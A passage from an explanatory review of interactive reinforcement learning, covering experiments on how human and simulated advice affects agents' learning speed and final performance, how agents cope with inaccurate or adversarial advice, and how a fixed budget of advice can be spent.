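| 50 episodes | 6.25 | 10 | 156 | 300 |
| 100 episodes | 10 | 10 | 600 | 800 |
| 1,000 episodes | 10 | 10 | 9,600 | 9,800 |

After 50 episodes the advised agent scores 60% higher than the unadvised one, but by 100 episodes the difference is gone. The gain in total reward shrinks from 92% to 33% and then to 2%. An experiment can therefore show a gain in final performance only if it runs until both agents have stopped improving.

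Taylor, Suay and Chernova (2011), in *Integrating Reinforcement Learning with Human Demonstrations of Varying Ability*, reported these measures separately. Their task was Keepaway, a simulated soccer game in which three keepers try to hold on to the ball while two takers try to win it. The keeper with the ball can hold it or pass to either teammate, and the reward is the time until the keepers lose the ball. A person first played 20 episodes, which took less than three minutes. This is demonstration rather than advice, but the system, Human-Agent Transfer, turned it into something very like stored advice. It summarised the person's choices in four if-then rules, and a SARSA agent then used the rules in one of three ways:

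- **Value bonus:** the agent adds 10 to the value of the action that the rules recommend.
- **Extra action:** the agent gets a fourth option, "do what the rules recommend", and learns its value like that of any other action.
- **Policy reuse:** the agent follows the rules with a fading probability, as in Fernández and Veloso's method.

With the first two methods, the agent also had to follow the rules for the first 100 episodes. The table gives averages over ten runs of 30 simulated hours each. "Change at the start" is the difference from an unaided beginner, and total reward is the sum of the average episode lengths at each hour.

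| Method | Change at the start (seconds) | Hours to reach 14 seconds | Total reward | Final level (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No demonstration | – | 13.5 | 380 | 14.3 |
| Value bonus | +0.57 | 10.1 | 401 | 15.1 |
| Extra action | −0.29 | 8.6 | 407 | 16.0 |
| Policy reuse | −0.30 | 7.9 | 411 | 15.2 |

Policy reuse reached 14 seconds in 41% less time but raised total reward by only 8%. All three gains in total reward were statistically significant, but for final performance, only the gain from the extra action was significant.

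Taylor and colleagues repeated the policy-reuse test with two more teachers, whose agents finished at 15.7 and 16.2 seconds, both significantly above 14.3. A lasting gain is possible here because the agents did not store their values in a table. But the quality of the teaching seems to have mattered only early on. One teacher's games lasted 10.5 seconds on average and gave the agent a head start of 3.35 seconds. When they ran the game about five times faster, the same teacher's games lasted only 4.3 seconds, and the agent started 2.37 seconds below an unaided beginner. It still finished at 16.0 seconds, not significantly different from the 15.7 it reached after the better demonstrations. With only three teachers, it is hard to know what produced the higher final levels.

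### Training time with people as advisers

In Sophie's Kitchen, guided players needed fewer than half as many actions as unguided ones. Suay (2016), a doctoral thesis at Worcester Polytechnic Institute, includes a test of the same method on a real robot, run with Sonia Chernova. Nao, a small humanoid robot, sat at a table and had to learn to photograph an object, pick it up and drop it in one of two cups, depending on whether the object was plain or patterned. The teacher guided the robot by clicking one of five regions in a webcam picture, which narrowed its 11 actions to between two and five. The robot then used epsilon-greedy within that set, with ε falling from 0.1 to 0. The teacher also supplied all the reward.

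Suay tested whether guidance helps more when there are more states. In the small version, the camera software reported only "plain" or "patterned", which gave 360 states. In the large version, it reported four rougher measurements, none of which was enough alone to tell plain from patterned, which gave 6,480 states. The figures are averages of three runs.

| | Small, no guidance | Small, guidance | Large, no guidance | Large, guidance |
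|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training time (minutes) | 18 | 14 | 55 | 31 |
| Actions | 135 | 82 | 367 | 201 |
| Different states visited | 22 | 11 | 69 | 43 |
| Guidance messages | 0 | 44 | 0 | 114 |

Guidance reduced training time by 22% in the small version and 44% in the large one. (The text of the thesis gives 28% for the small version, which does not match its table.) The reduction in actions also grew, from 39% to 45%, but the reduction in states visited fell from 48% to 38%. In the small version, training time fell much less than the number of actions because each action took about 10 seconds with guidance, compared with 8 without.

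All 12 runs had the same teacher, Suay, who had practised a great deal and knew which condition was which. Training stopped once the robot could sort three objects into each cup without help, so every robot finished at the same level and the experiment measures only speed. Suay first tried the value-weighted random choice from the Sophie's Kitchen pseudocode, and training took over 80 minutes even in the small version. Switching to epsilon-greedy exploration seems to have saved more time than guidance did.

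Beginners did far worse in another of Suay's experiments, in which 31 people each had ten minutes to teach the Nao to catch small crawling toys, again with rewards and guidance. The robot could pick up, sweep or wait, and the software divided its view of the table into 100 squares. Even the best-trained robot learned the right action in only about 22% of them. The experiment had no unadvised robot for comparison, so we can't tell whether the advice helped. The experimenters themselves could teach the task within ten minutes, which suggests that the beginners were held back more by not knowing the algorithm than by the time limit. Many of them saw no progress and either stopped giving rewards or changed how they gave them.

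Spoken instructions may be easier for beginners to use. In *Newtonian Action Advice*, Krening and Feigh (2019) designed an agent that treats an instruction like a push. If the person says "right", the agent keeps moving right for a set number of steps, then goes back to choosing for itself with Bayesian Q-learning. It also stores the instruction for each state it passes through on the way that doesn't already have one, and follows it whenever it returns to that state, until the person says something different. They compared this agent with one that learned from praise and criticism through Griffith and colleagues' policy shaping. Both agents had to find an injured person in a small maze and carry them to the exit while avoiding a radiation leak.

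Twenty-four people trained both agents, in random order, and stopped when they were satisfied or no longer wanted to continue. They gave about the same number of inputs to each. The agent that took instructions needed less training time, earned more reward and finished in fewer steps. People also found it significantly less frustrating, more intelligent and clearer about how it used their input. When they explained their frustration, they mentioned feeling powerless, instructions that were complicated to give and agents that were hard to understand or slow to respond, but nobody mentioned training time or reward.

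This part of the study had no agent learning without advice, so it cannot show how much time advice saves. The two agents also differed in more than their learning rule. One needed to recognise only four words. People could criticise the other however they liked, and it relied on software trained on film reviews to classify whether a comment was positive. Some of the frustration may have come from that software.

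### How accurate people are, and how long they keep going

Bignold, Cruz and colleagues (2022), in *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, studied the advice people give. Twenty university students with no experience of machine learning each trained one agent on Mountain Car. Ten rated the car's last action as good or bad, and their rating added 1 to the reward or subtracted 1 from it. The other ten told the car to accelerate left or right, which it always did. Without advice, the car used epsilon-greedy with ε = 0.05. The researchers had told everyone beforehand that the best strategy is to keep accelerating in the direction the car is already moving. Participants had about half a second per step to press a key, and they could stop when they thought the car had learned or when they got tired.

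| | Judging the last action | Recommending the next one |
|---|---|---|
| Advice that was correct | 48.5% | 94.9% |
| Steps on which people gave advice | 26.9% | 47.3% |

The students who recommended actions also gave advice for longer, on more than twice as many steps in total (p = 0.037), but the average over both groups was only 9.15 advised steps per person. Most people in both groups said they were happy with the amount of time they had put in.

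The difference in accuracy is far too large to be due to chance. The difference in how often people gave advice is less certain, with a p-value of 0.11. Bignold and colleagues counted it as significant only because they set their threshold at 0.1146, the exact p-value of another of their comparisons, instead of the usual 0.05.

Both groups knew the same strategy, so the judges' poor accuracy was most likely due to delay. If the car accelerates left when it should go right and a student presses "bad" a moment too late, the car may already be accelerating right, and the criticism then applies to a correct action. This happens often because an untrained agent changes its action often. A late recommendation to go right is usually still correct, because in Mountain Car the best action rarely changes from one step to the next. The recommendations were least accurate in the middle of the valley,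 where the best action does change. In a task where it changed all the time, late recommendations might be no better than late judgements.

The students who judged also showed the same leaning towards praise as the players of Sophie's Kitchen, with 66% of their judgements positive.

The experiment was not designed to compare how well the agents learned. For that, Bignold and colleagues cite Griffith and colleagues' experiments, which they describe as comparing recommended actions with judgements. But Advise, the method that did best in those experiments, learned from the same "right" and "wrong" labels as the methods it was compared with. The experiments show that how an agent uses judgements affects how well it learns, but not whether it would learn faster from recommendations.

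### What simulated advisers leave out

Bignold and colleagues tested their method of storing and reusing advice with simulated advisers that matched the students' accuracy and how often they gave advice. They trained agents on Mountain Car 100 times for each kind of adviser and used an unaided Q-learner as the baseline. When choosing their own actions, the agents used epsilon-greedy exploration with ε = 0.1. The "half as good" advisers had half the students' accuracy and gave advice half as often.

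| Simulated adviser | Pieces of advice per run, no memory | Pieces of advice per run, with memory |
|---|---|---|
| Recommends, perfect | 54,083 | 253 |
| Recommends, like the students | 134,590 | 255 |
| Recommends, half as good | 193,170 | 63 |
| Judges, perfect | 58,355 | 668 |
| Judges, like the students | 486,503 | 117 |
| Judges, half as good | 500,499 | 47 |

When the advice was as good as the students', an agent that didn't remember it learned faster than the unaided agent, and one that did remember it solved the task almost immediately. When the adviser was half as good, remembering advice made the agent do worse because it kept following bad recommendations. Agents that received general rules learned about as fast as those that received advice one state at a time, and the adviser had to step in much less often. Two rules are enough to describe the whole strategy in Mountain Car.

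Even a "realistic" simulated adviser can behave very unlike a person. The students gave about nine pieces of advice each, while the program modelled on them gave 134,590 to an agent without a memory. At half a second per step, and with advice on 47% of steps, a person would have to watch the car for almost 40 hours to give that much. The equivalent for judgements is about 250 hours. The result for agents without a memory therefore applies to an adviser who never gets tired or bored. A patient person could give the 255 pieces of advice that the agent with a memory needed, so that result is more useful in practice.

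Simulated advisers also make different kinds of mistakes from people. A person's mistakes cluster where the right answer changes quickly, but the program makes them at random, by swapping the best action for another one. This may explain why an agent with a memory learned faster than the unaided one from judgements that were right only 48% of the time. If the program judges the car against the swapped action, it approves of the best action 48% of the time and of each of the other two only 26% of the time, so its judgements still favour the best action. A person's judgements might not do so if they are wrong because they arrive late.

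A simulated adviser also keeps the same strategy throughout, while Suay's beginners changed theirs. A learner that interprets every reward the same way can't detect when its trainer starts using rewards differently.

People can also teach better than the programs that simulate them. Krening and Feigh tested their agent with a simulated adviser that gave instructions on a random 20% of steps. When each instruction lasted five steps instead of one, the agent did better at first but worse later, because it sometimes stored an instruction that sent it into a wall and then kept bumping into the wall for many episodes. A person would have seen the problem and said something. With two well-placed instructions, "down" and then "right", the same agent took the shortest route in every episode from the first. If the researchers had relied on the simulation with random timing, they might have rejected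 a setting that suits people well. Cederborg and colleagues' volunteers also taught Pac-Man better than a program that had only one winning strategy.

Simulated advisers are useful for comparing algorithms under identical conditions, and 100 runs with a person would rarely be practical. But the gains they produce are a poor guide to how much a person's advice would help, and can either overestimate or underestimate it.

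### Do advised agents end up better?

Several experiments with simulated advisers appear to show that advised agents end up performing better. *Improving interactive reinforcement learning* (Cruz, Magg and colleagues, 2018) used trained agents as advisers in a 53-state table-cleaning task, similar to the one in the comparison of exploration rules. Agents could finish the task by a shorter or a longer route. The adviser with the best record, a "specialist", nearly always took the shorter route and averaged a reward of 0.11 per episode during its own training. Another adviser, a "polymath", had practised both routes about equally and averaged slightly less than 0. Each advised 100 learners on a quarter of their steps, and the learners used SARSA with epsilon-greedy exploration at ε = 0.1.

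Learners advised by the specialist improved a little faster than unaided ones but earned similar rewards after 400 episodes. Those advised by the polymath improved faster still and reached a higher reward. The specialist had hardly visited the states on the longer route, so it had no useful advice for a learner there. This fits the jump-starting result that a guide has to reach the right states, though Cruz and colleagues tested only one adviser of each type.

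They also varied how often the adviser spoke, how often the advice was right and how often the learner followed it. Accuracy mattered much more than frequency. Perfect advice helped even learners that followed only a quarter of it. But advice that was right 75% of the time gave no clear benefit over learning alone, and giving more of it slightly reduced the reward.

The higher reward earned by the polymath's learners is weak evidence that they ended up performing better. Training lasted 3,000 episodes, but the published curves stop at 500, so the unaided agents may have caught up later. The adviser was also still giving advice on a quarter of the steps when the researchers measured reward, so the advised agents earned more partly because the adviser was making some of their decisions, including some that would otherwise have been random.

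A more recent experiment shows how large this effect can be. In *Broad-Persistent Advising in Interactive Reinforcement Learning via Latent State Encoding*, Liang and Cruz (2026) trained an agent to control Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, while hiding two of its velocity readings. With help from an adviser that had access to all the readings, the agent earned a reward of about 2,500 per episode during training. When the researchers removed the adviser and switched off exploration, it earned about 1,400. The training curve therefore overstated the agent's performance on its own by almost 80%.

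That agent was meant to serve as an adviser. The main experiment tested a new way to reuse stored advice in similar states. Earlier versions sorted states into groups and shared advice within each group, which is crude for a robot like Ant, whose state consists of 105 numbers. When Liang and Cruz repeated that method, all of Ant's states fell into two groups. Their version uses a neural network, trained beforehand on the adviser's behaviour, to compare the agent's last 16 states with the situations in which it received advice. When the adviser is silent, the agent finds up to five close matches and takes the action advised in most of them. If the actions are numbers, such as forces, it takes the average. The chance of reusing advice falls more slowly than in the earlier versions.

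The simulated adviser spoke on half of all steps and was always right in the main tests. Over nine runs per task, the new method gave better early results than older ways of using advice in Cart Pole, Ant and the version of Ant with hidden readings. It also helped early on in Inverted Pendulum, but the agent's reward later fell. Inverted Pendulum is almost the same task as Cart Pole, except that the agent sets the exact force instead of choosing between two pushes. Liang and Cruz suspect the reward fell because averaging kept mixing unsuitable advice into the agent's actions. In Ant, a looser definition of "similar" improved the start of training but eventually stopped the agent from settling on a good policy. They report results with the adviser's accuracy lowered to 0.9 only for Ant, where the new method was as sensitive to mistakes as the others.

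As they acknowledge, part of the early gain may come from training the neural network on the adviser's behaviour, which gives the agent extra information about the right actions. A person could hardly take this adviser's place, because each piece of advice in Ant consists of eight separate joint forces and the agent receives advice on every second step.

Advice can also leave an agent worse off at the end of training. In Bignold and colleagues' tests on Mountain Car, agents whose simulated advisers knew only what to do at the bottom of the valley ended up behaving worse than the unaided agent. The researchers think the stored advice faded too slowly and was still interfering with what the agents had learned for themselves. If so, more training might have let the agents recover, just as it might have erased an early lead.

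All of these comparisons rank agents by the environment's reward, but the person giving the advice may rank them differently. In Krening and Feigh's maze, the shortest route passes right next to the radiation and earns 102 points. Four simulated instructions sent the agent on a safer route that earns 100, and it took that route every time. The advice slightly lowered the agent's final reward, but the result would have satisfied a person who wanted the agent to keep well away from the radiation.

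## What happens when the advice is wrong?

Advice can be wrong in different ways, and a remedy for one fault may do nothing about another. In the example state, the agent values left at 2, right at 1, and up and down at 0, while the true value of right is 4.5. An adviser could go wrong there in four ways:

- A slip is a chance mistake. The adviser knows that right is best but presses the wrong button, and will probably press the correct one next time.
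- A fixed error comes back on every visit. The adviser believes that up leads to the exit and always recommends it here, while giving good advice elsewhere.
- A ceiling is advice that helps at first and holds the agent back later. "Go left" is a useful tip for a beginner, but an agent that keeps following it never earns more than 2.
- Sabotage is deliberate. The adviser recommends a bad action here and in every other state.

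Simulated advisers mostly make random mistakes. Kessler Faulkner, Short and Thomaz argue in *Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Inaccurate Feedback* that real errors often depend on the state and the action. Someone who doesn't know how far a robot's arm can bend may recommend impossible movements near the limits of its joints and sensible ones elsewhere. Sensor errors can also depend on the state. In their robot experiment, the gripper completely hid the target cup from the camera in a quarter of the positions, so the software could repeatedly misjudge moves in the same places.

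### How a repeated error defeats policy shaping

Suppose the adviser consistently mistakes up for the best action, and the agent uses policy shaping with C = 0.8 and assumes that only one action is best. Each approval of up then multiplies its odds against every other action by 4.

| Approvals of up | Chance of up | Chance of right | Chance of up if the agent knew the true values |
|---|---|---|---|
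| 0 | 0.083 | 0.225 | 0.010 |
| 1 | 0.265 | 0.180 | 0.039 |
| 2 | 0.590 | 0.100 | 0.140 |
| 3 | 0.852 | 0.036 | 0.394 |
| 5 | 0.989 | 0.003 | 0.912 |
| 10 | 0.99999 | 0.000003 | 0.9999 |

After two mistaken approvals, up is already the agent's most likely choice. After ten, it tries right about once in 386,000 visits. The agent's own learning doesn't correct this, as the last column shows, because five approvals outweigh even perfectly accurate values at temperature 1.

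Slips do far less harm. If an adviser slips on a fifth of labels, then of ten labels for up, about eight would be criticism and two approval. Having six more criticisms than approvals divides the odds of up by 4,096.

The formula goes wrong because it treats every label as independent evidence. Ten independent mistakes in a row, each with a probability of 0.2, would happen about once in ten million times, so the agent becomes almost certain that up is best. But a person with a false belief repeats the same mistake. If there is a 20% chance that the adviser is wrong about up, and they always repeat what they believe, ten approvals contain no more information than one, and the probability that up is best should stay at 0.265 after the first.

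Griffith and colleagues assumed that an adviser's mistakes are random, so they could argue that enough feedback would reveal the best policy with certainty, as long as C, the probability that feedback is correct, isn't 0.5. But if the adviser makes the same mistake every time, more feedback only makes the agent surer of the wrong action. In one respect this is worse than sabotage, because a saboteur is wrong everywhere and the agent can detect them in any state it has already mastered. An adviser with one false belief may be right 95% of the time, which justifies a high C overall but makes the one error more damaging, because the agent trusts it as much as the rest of the advice.

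### Letting the advice expire

The simplest defence is to follow advice for a while and then drop it, whatever its quality, as policy reuse does. The designer has to guess how long the advice will be useful, and a wrong guess can do a lot of harm. In *Adaptive Expert Guidance for Efficient On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, Affinita, Xu and colleagues (2026) tried three schedules in simulated tasks where a guide program controlled the agent for part of each episode. The guide's share fell steadily from 100% to zero over the first 1, 2.5 or 5 million steps, and training continued to 20 million steps.

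No schedule suited every task. In a large maze with a locked room, where a perfect score is about 1, learners scored 0 with the shortest schedule, 0.46 with the middle one and 0.77 with the longest. On a course with lava to avoid, where the guide was poor, the middle schedule did best, scoring 0.64 against 0.56 for the shortest and 0.45 for the longest. In a task to make a simulated humanoid stand, learners scored about 35 points with all three schedules, while a learner without a guide scored 936. These learners used neural networks, so the proof that a tabular Q-learner recovers from bad advice doesn't cover them.

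An agent can also stop following advice separately in each state. Krening, Harrison and colleagues (2017), in *Learning From Explanations Using Sentiment and Advice in RL*, built an agent that learned a Mario game from advice about objects, such as "jump on enemies". People gave no distances or speeds, so the agent had to find out where the advice applied. It kept a separate table of Q-values for each type of object, with the object's position relative to Mario as the state. For each new position, the agent followed the advice a set number of times (25, for example) while updating its Q-values as usual, then ignored the advice there and relied on its Q-values. It also explored randomly some of the time throughout.

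For example, one piece of advice was to jump right quickly at a Goomba, a common enemy. The agent learned that the jump worked when the Goomba was a medium distance to the right. It also learned not to jump when the Goomba was directly overhead, because Mario then hit it with his head and got hurt.

Five people supplied advice for the tests, and one of the researchers wrote adversarial advice, meant to make the agent earn as little reward as possible. After 400 rounds of training, the agent with the best advice fell into about 16% of the chasms it met. The agent with adversarial advice fell into 34%, the same as an agent with no advice, so it had completely recovered from the bad advice. The agent couldn't see Mario's speed, which affects whether a jump succeeds, so chasms were hard to learn about by trial and error. This may be why good advice had a lasting advantage.

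An agent could take longer to abandon mediocre advice than adversarial advice. If the adviser in the example state says "down" and the agent earns a penalty each time, the value of "down" becomes negative, and every untried action with a value of 0 looks better. If the adviser says "left", the agent learns that "left" is worth 2 and tries other actions only when it explores at random. At the lowest exploration rate in the Mario experiment, ε = 0.15, an agent with four actions would then try "right" about once in 27 visits. Krening and colleagues found that when a coin was up and to the right of Mario, the agent quickly abandoned adversarial advice but followed merely adequate advice for much longer.

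### Estimating how accurate each adviser is

Expiry treats good and bad advisers alike. Yamagata, McConville and Santos-Rodríguez (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills*, instead extended policy shaping so that the agent estimates C for each adviser as it learns. For each action that has received labels, it goes through these steps:

1. It calculates P, the probability that the action is the best one in that state, from its own policy and the labels so far.
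2. It estimates how many labels were correct: C = (P × approvals + (1 − P) × criticisms) / all labels.
3. It recalculates P with the new C and repeats both steps until the numbers settle.
4. It merges the result into a running average for that adviser, in which states with many labels and large action values count more.

Suppose the agent has learned the true values in the example state, so its policy gives the action "up" a probability of 0.01. If an adviser has approved of "up" three times and criticised it once, the first estimate of C is (0.01 × 3 + 0.99 × 1)/4 = 0.255. This adviser is wrong more often than right, but the agent can still use the advice. At C = 0.2, an approval divides the action's odds by 4, as a criticism does at C = 0.8.

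The researchers tested the method on small Pac-Man boards with eight simulated advisers whose accuracy, C, ranged from 0.2 to 0.9. Each adviser commented on a fifth of the moves. The agent's estimates of their accuracy converged to the true values, and it learned faster than both an unadvised Q-learner and an agent that assumed C = 0.8 for everyone. In tests with one adviser at a time, advisers with accuracies of 0.2 and 0.8 were about equally helpful, but the harm was severe when the agent wrongly assumed an accuracy of 0.8.

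These results cover random mistakes and deliberately wrong advice, but not errors that an adviser repeats in the same states. An adviser who is always wrong in a fifth of the states and always right in the rest would get a C of 0.8, the value that led to near-certainty about the action "up" in the table above. Yamagata and colleagues recognise the problem and suggest estimating C separately for groups of states. Adding advisers helps only if they make different mistakes, because the method multiplies their evidence together as if they were independent, so a misconception shared by five people would be counted five times.

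Estimating the adviser's accuracy is also circular, because the agent judges the adviser by its own policy, which is poor early on. In the example state, the policy gives right a probability of only 0.225, so when a perfect adviser approves of right, the first estimate of that adviser's accuracy is 0.225. Repeating the calculation lowers the estimate further. The weighting reduces the problem by giving no weight to a state whose values are all still 0, but it works only if the values start at or near 0.

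### Judging feedback one state at a time

Kessler Faulkner and colleagues designed REPaIR for errors that depend on the state. It relies on the total reward of each episode, which advisers cannot corrupt. For every combination of state, action and feedback, the agent records the highest total reward it has earned in an episode that included that combination. It then rescales these totals so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. Approval of an action gets a trust score equal to the rescaled total, and criticism gets 1 minus that total. The agent keeps feedback with a high score, reverses feedback with a very low one, and ignores the rest.

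If every episode in which the agent moved up ended with the lowest total reward, approval of moving up scores 0 and the agent treats it as criticism. Ten approvals then count as ten criticisms, so the method can correct an error that the adviser keeps repeating. But it could also misjudge an action that the agent has tried only in episodes that failed for other reasons.

The main test was a simulated task in which the agent had to put four objects in one bin and two in another. Feedback was always correct in some states and always wrong in the others. The researchers ran three existing methods at ten levels of trust each, and compared them with versions that used REPaIR and a fixed trust of 0.8. Each cell in the table gives the number of trust levels, out of ten, at which the existing method did significantly worse than the REPaIR version, followed by the number at which it did significantly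 better.

| States with correct feedback | Control sharing | Action biasing | Policy shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7 / 2 | 7 / 2 | 5 / 4 |
| 20% | 7 / 2 | 7 / 1 | 6 / 0 |
| 40% | 8 / 0 | 10 / 0 | 10 / 0 |
| 60% | 0 / 4 | 3 / 4 | 5 / 3 |
| 80% | 0 / 4 | 3 / 3 | 5 / 2 |
| 100% | 3 / 5 | 1 / 6 | 6 / 3 |

REPaIR helped most when the majority of the feedback was wrong. With control sharing and action biasing, the advantage disappeared once 60% of states had correct feedback. With policy shaping, the advantage appeared to last. But half of policy shaping's ten trust levels were below 0.5, which makes the agent treat correct approval as criticism, so those settings are easy to beat when the feedback is perfect.

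A real robot also used the method to learn to grasp a cup, with feedback from the unreliable camera software. It averaged a higher score with REPaIR (1,788) than with plain policy shaping at C = 0.8 (1,680) or C = 0.2 (1,027). Each condition had only five runs, and the differences were not significant (p = 0.44).

### When the robot questions the person

A robot can also tell the person that it disagrees. In *Multi-Channel Interactive Reinforcement Learning for Sequential Tasks*, Koert, Kircher and colleagues (2020) gave a robot arm a self-confidence parameter, β. With probability β the robot follows its own Q-values, and otherwise it follows a stored record of the person's advice. If the person suggests an action that doesn't have the highest Q-value, then with probability β the robot objects and proposes an alternative. The person makes the final decision.

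The team designed a task in which people were bound to give some wrong advice. The robot had to sort orange and blue objects into two boxes by weight, which it could feel but the people couldn't see. Colour was irrelevant, but it was the only difference people could notice. They could still help with the general procedure, such as going to the object before trying to pick it up.

In simulation, random advice about the boxes slowed learning, but a robot with self-confidence did slightly better than one with no adviser. That result assumed the simulated person accepted every objection. In the experiment with 20 inexperienced people, the robot's policy reached the maximum reward after a median of 12 episodes when people suggested actions and 11 when they judged them, both significantly fewer than the 16.5 without help. But everyone worked with a robot that had self-confidence, so the experiment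 can't show how much of the gain came from self-confidence and how much from good advice about the procedure.

Only eight of the 20 people accepted all of the robot's objections, six refused more than 60% of them, and one refused every one. Some refused once or twice to see what would happen, then began to trust the robot. Others resented being corrected, and one wrote, "I feel, you want to force your opinion on me". Many wanted the robot to explain its reasons. When people could choose the action themselves, refusing an objection could put an object in the wrong box even after the robot had learned the correct rule.

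Despite its name, β followed a fixed schedule rather than measuring how much the robot knew. It stayed at 0 for the first seven episodes, then rose by 0.2 per episode until it reached 1. Koert and colleagues acknowledge that they tuned this schedule by hand to the task, and they suggest basing β instead on how far the Q-values have settled in each part of the task. A schedule like theirs could make a robot object confidently in states it has hardly visited.

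### Choosing the method during training

Since methods differ in how badly wrong advice affects them, an agent could try several and keep the one that works. Yu, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Shaping Strategies in Human-in-the-loop Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, gave an agent the four methods that Knox and Stone had compared: action biasing, control sharing, reward shaping and Q augmentation. The agent picks one for each episode by softmax over their scores. After the episode, it adjusts all four scores according to the reward it earned, so one episode provides evidence about several methods. The adjustments are largest for the methods most likely to have chosen the same actions.

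In Cart Pole, which has only two actions, advice with C = 0.5 is no better than a coin flip. When a simulated adviser gave such advice at every step, control sharing never settled on a good policy, and the other three methods did far worse than plain Q-learning. At C = 0.51, reward shaping was already slightly better than Q-learning. Frequent errors did the most harm to methods that act directly on the choice of action, which had done best in Knox and Stone's tests. This order isn't universal, because a few errors badly harmed reward shaping and Q augmentation when the researchers made each label worth 100 points instead of 10.

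In Pac-Man, with advice from ten volunteers, the adaptive agent did best. In Cart Pole, where the volunteers found it hard to keep up, the separate methods were only slightly better than Q-learning. To test recovery, the researchers added plain Q-learning as a fifth option and made the other four give wrong guidance from episode 200. The agent detected the drop in reward and adapted. Without the fifth option, it could not have ignored the bad advice, because the other four all use advice. Even with that option, the agent picks one method for a whole episode, so it can't use an adviser's good advice in one state and ignore the same adviser's consistent error in another.

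### Letting the learner set the guide's share

Affinita and colleagues developed an alternative to the fixed schedules they tested, in which the agent learns how much control to give the guide. The guide can be any program that takes a state and returns an action, such as a hand-written controller or an agent trained on a related task. The learner uses proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard method that adjusts a policy network directly instead of learning Q-values. Training works as follows:

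1. The algorithm divides each episode into blocks, of 100 steps in most tasks.
2. At the start of each block, a random draw decides whether the guide or the learner controls the whole block. The guide's probability, λ, starts at 0.5 and can't go above 0.7.
3. A block's score is the reward earned during it plus the estimated value of the state where it ended, minus the estimated value of the state where it began.
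4. If the guide's blocks score higher than the learner's by more than a set margin, λ rises. Otherwise it falls.
5. The learner learns from reward on its own blocks and imitates the guide's actions on the guide's blocks.

Once λ reaches 0, the guide stops acting and ordinary PPO continues. The comparison is fair because the draw does not depend on the state, so the guide and the learner start their blocks from the same mix of states. Switching control at every step would give the algorithm little information, since the result of one action depends mostly on the actions that follow it.

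The margin is 0.3 times the standard deviation of the block scores. For a single block and a standard deviation of 5, the margin is 1.5. If the guide averages 3 and the learner 1, the gap of 2 exceeds the margin and the guide's share grows. If the learner improves to 2, the gap falls to 1 and the guide's share shrinks, even though the guide is still better. This addresses the ceiling that the guide's skill can place on the learner, because without a margin, nothing would shift control to a learner that had caught up by imitating the guide.

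The main test used 25 simulated control tasks, from balancing a pole to making a humanoid run. The guides were deliberately mediocre, and their returns averaged 0.60 of the best final return any method achieved, ranging from 0.26 to 0.97. The table shows the learners' final performance and how many steps they needed to reach 75% of that best return.

| Method | Median steps to reach 75% | Final return as a share of the best |
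|---|---|---|
| Learned share | 4.8 million | 0.96 |
| Jump-starting | 5.6 million | 0.91 |
| Imitating first, then PPO | 6.1 million | 0.90 |
| Fixed schedules | 6.2 to 8.7 million | 0.83 to 0.84 |
| PPO without a guide | 10.1 million | 0.78 |

The new method was the fastest on 16 of the 25 tasks, and PPO alone typically needed about 2.5 times as many steps. The same settings worked for all 25 tasks. On nine grid mazes, where the guides averaged 0.73 of the maximum, the new method finished at 0.96 and PPO at 0.34. Imitating the guides first was faster where it worked.

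Two further experiments tested guides with different faults. In the first, the guide balanced a pole by planning ahead with a model of the cart. The guide's share reached zero after 9.8 million steps when the model was accurate, and after 2.2 million when it underestimated the masses by 90%. Even with the inaccurate model, the learner finished above PPO alone. In the second, the agent had to cross slippery ice full of holes. The guide planned the shortest path without accounting for slipping, and never reached the goal. The learner reached it in 98.5% of attempts, because it followed the guide's general route but learned to keep away from the holes. Jump-starting with the same guide succeeded in 28% of attempts, and PPO alone never succeeded.

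A guide that always makes the same mistakes can therefore still be useful, as long as the learner also acts for itself in the same states. But λ is one number for the whole task, so the algorithm can't ignore a guide only in the states where it fails. These guides were also programs that gave advice at every step of their blocks, over millions of steps, which a person could not do. Nobody has yet shown that the comparison works with the small amount of advice a person can give.

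### What suspicion costs

An agent that is quick to distrust bad advice is also slower to benefit from good advice. In the example state, if the agent assumes C = 0.8, three correct approvals of "right" raise that action's probability to 0.95, while three mistaken approvals of "up" raise its probability to 0.85. A more cautious agent that assumes C = 0.6 chooses "up" with a probability of only 0.23 after the same mistaken approvals, but it also chooses "right" with a probability of only 0.49 after the correct ones.

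Affinita and colleagues measured this trade-off by changing the margin. With no margin, the guide kept some control until the end of training on 13 of the 25 tasks and limited the learner's performance. With a margin ten times the usual size, the algorithm stopped using the guide after 0.6 million steps on average, before the learner had benefited much from it. Final returns were highest with a margin between these two.

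At the usual setting, the learner may also do worse than a good guide. It finished below its own guide on two of the 25 tasks, the ones with the two best guides (0.92 and 0.97 of the best return). PPO alone did better than the guided learner on both. With five runs per task, this could be chance, but an agent that replaces a nearly perfect guide has little room to improve on it.

If an agent waits for evidence before trusting advice, it can miss good advice when it would help most, because that is when the agent has the least experience to judge it by. In a simulator, following bad advice wastes only time, so it makes sense to trust the adviser at first and withdraw that trust as evidence builds up. This is riskier with a robot, which may break something the first time it follows bad advice.

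## When is a person's advice worth asking for?

People have limited patience for advising. The students who trained Mountain Car agents gave only about nine pieces of advice each. An adviser also wastes effort by commenting in states where the agent would have chosen well anyway. Researchers therefore give the adviser a budget, a fixed number of pieces of advice, and study in which states to use it.

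### Spending a fixed budget

Torrey and Taylor (2013), in *Teaching on a Budget*, compared four ways to do this:

- **Early advising** uses up the budget in the first states the agent meets, when it knows least.
- **Importance advising** saves the budget for states where the choice of action matters a lot.
- **Mistake correcting** adds a further condition. The agent announces its next action, and the adviser speaks only if the state is important and the action is wrong.
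- **Predictive advising** works the same way, except that the adviser predicts the agent's next action from its past behaviour.

The importance of a state is the gap between its highest and lowest action values:

I(s) = max Q(s,a) − min Q(s,a)

The adviser supplies the values because a beginner's estimates are unreliable. In the example state, the true values are 4.5 for right, 2 for left and 0 for up and down, so the importance is 4.5. The agent's own estimates of 2, 1, 0 and 0 would give an importance of only 2. A state with values 0.1, 0.1, 0 and 0 has an importance of 0.1. An agent choosing at random in that state would lose only 0.05 on average, so the adviser should stay silent.

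The importance measure is crude because it ignores how many actions are good. A state whose four actions have values of 4.5, 4.5, 4.5 and 0 also has an importance of 4.5, although three of them are equally good. Mistake correcting avoids this problem because the adviser gives advice only when the agent is about to choose badly.

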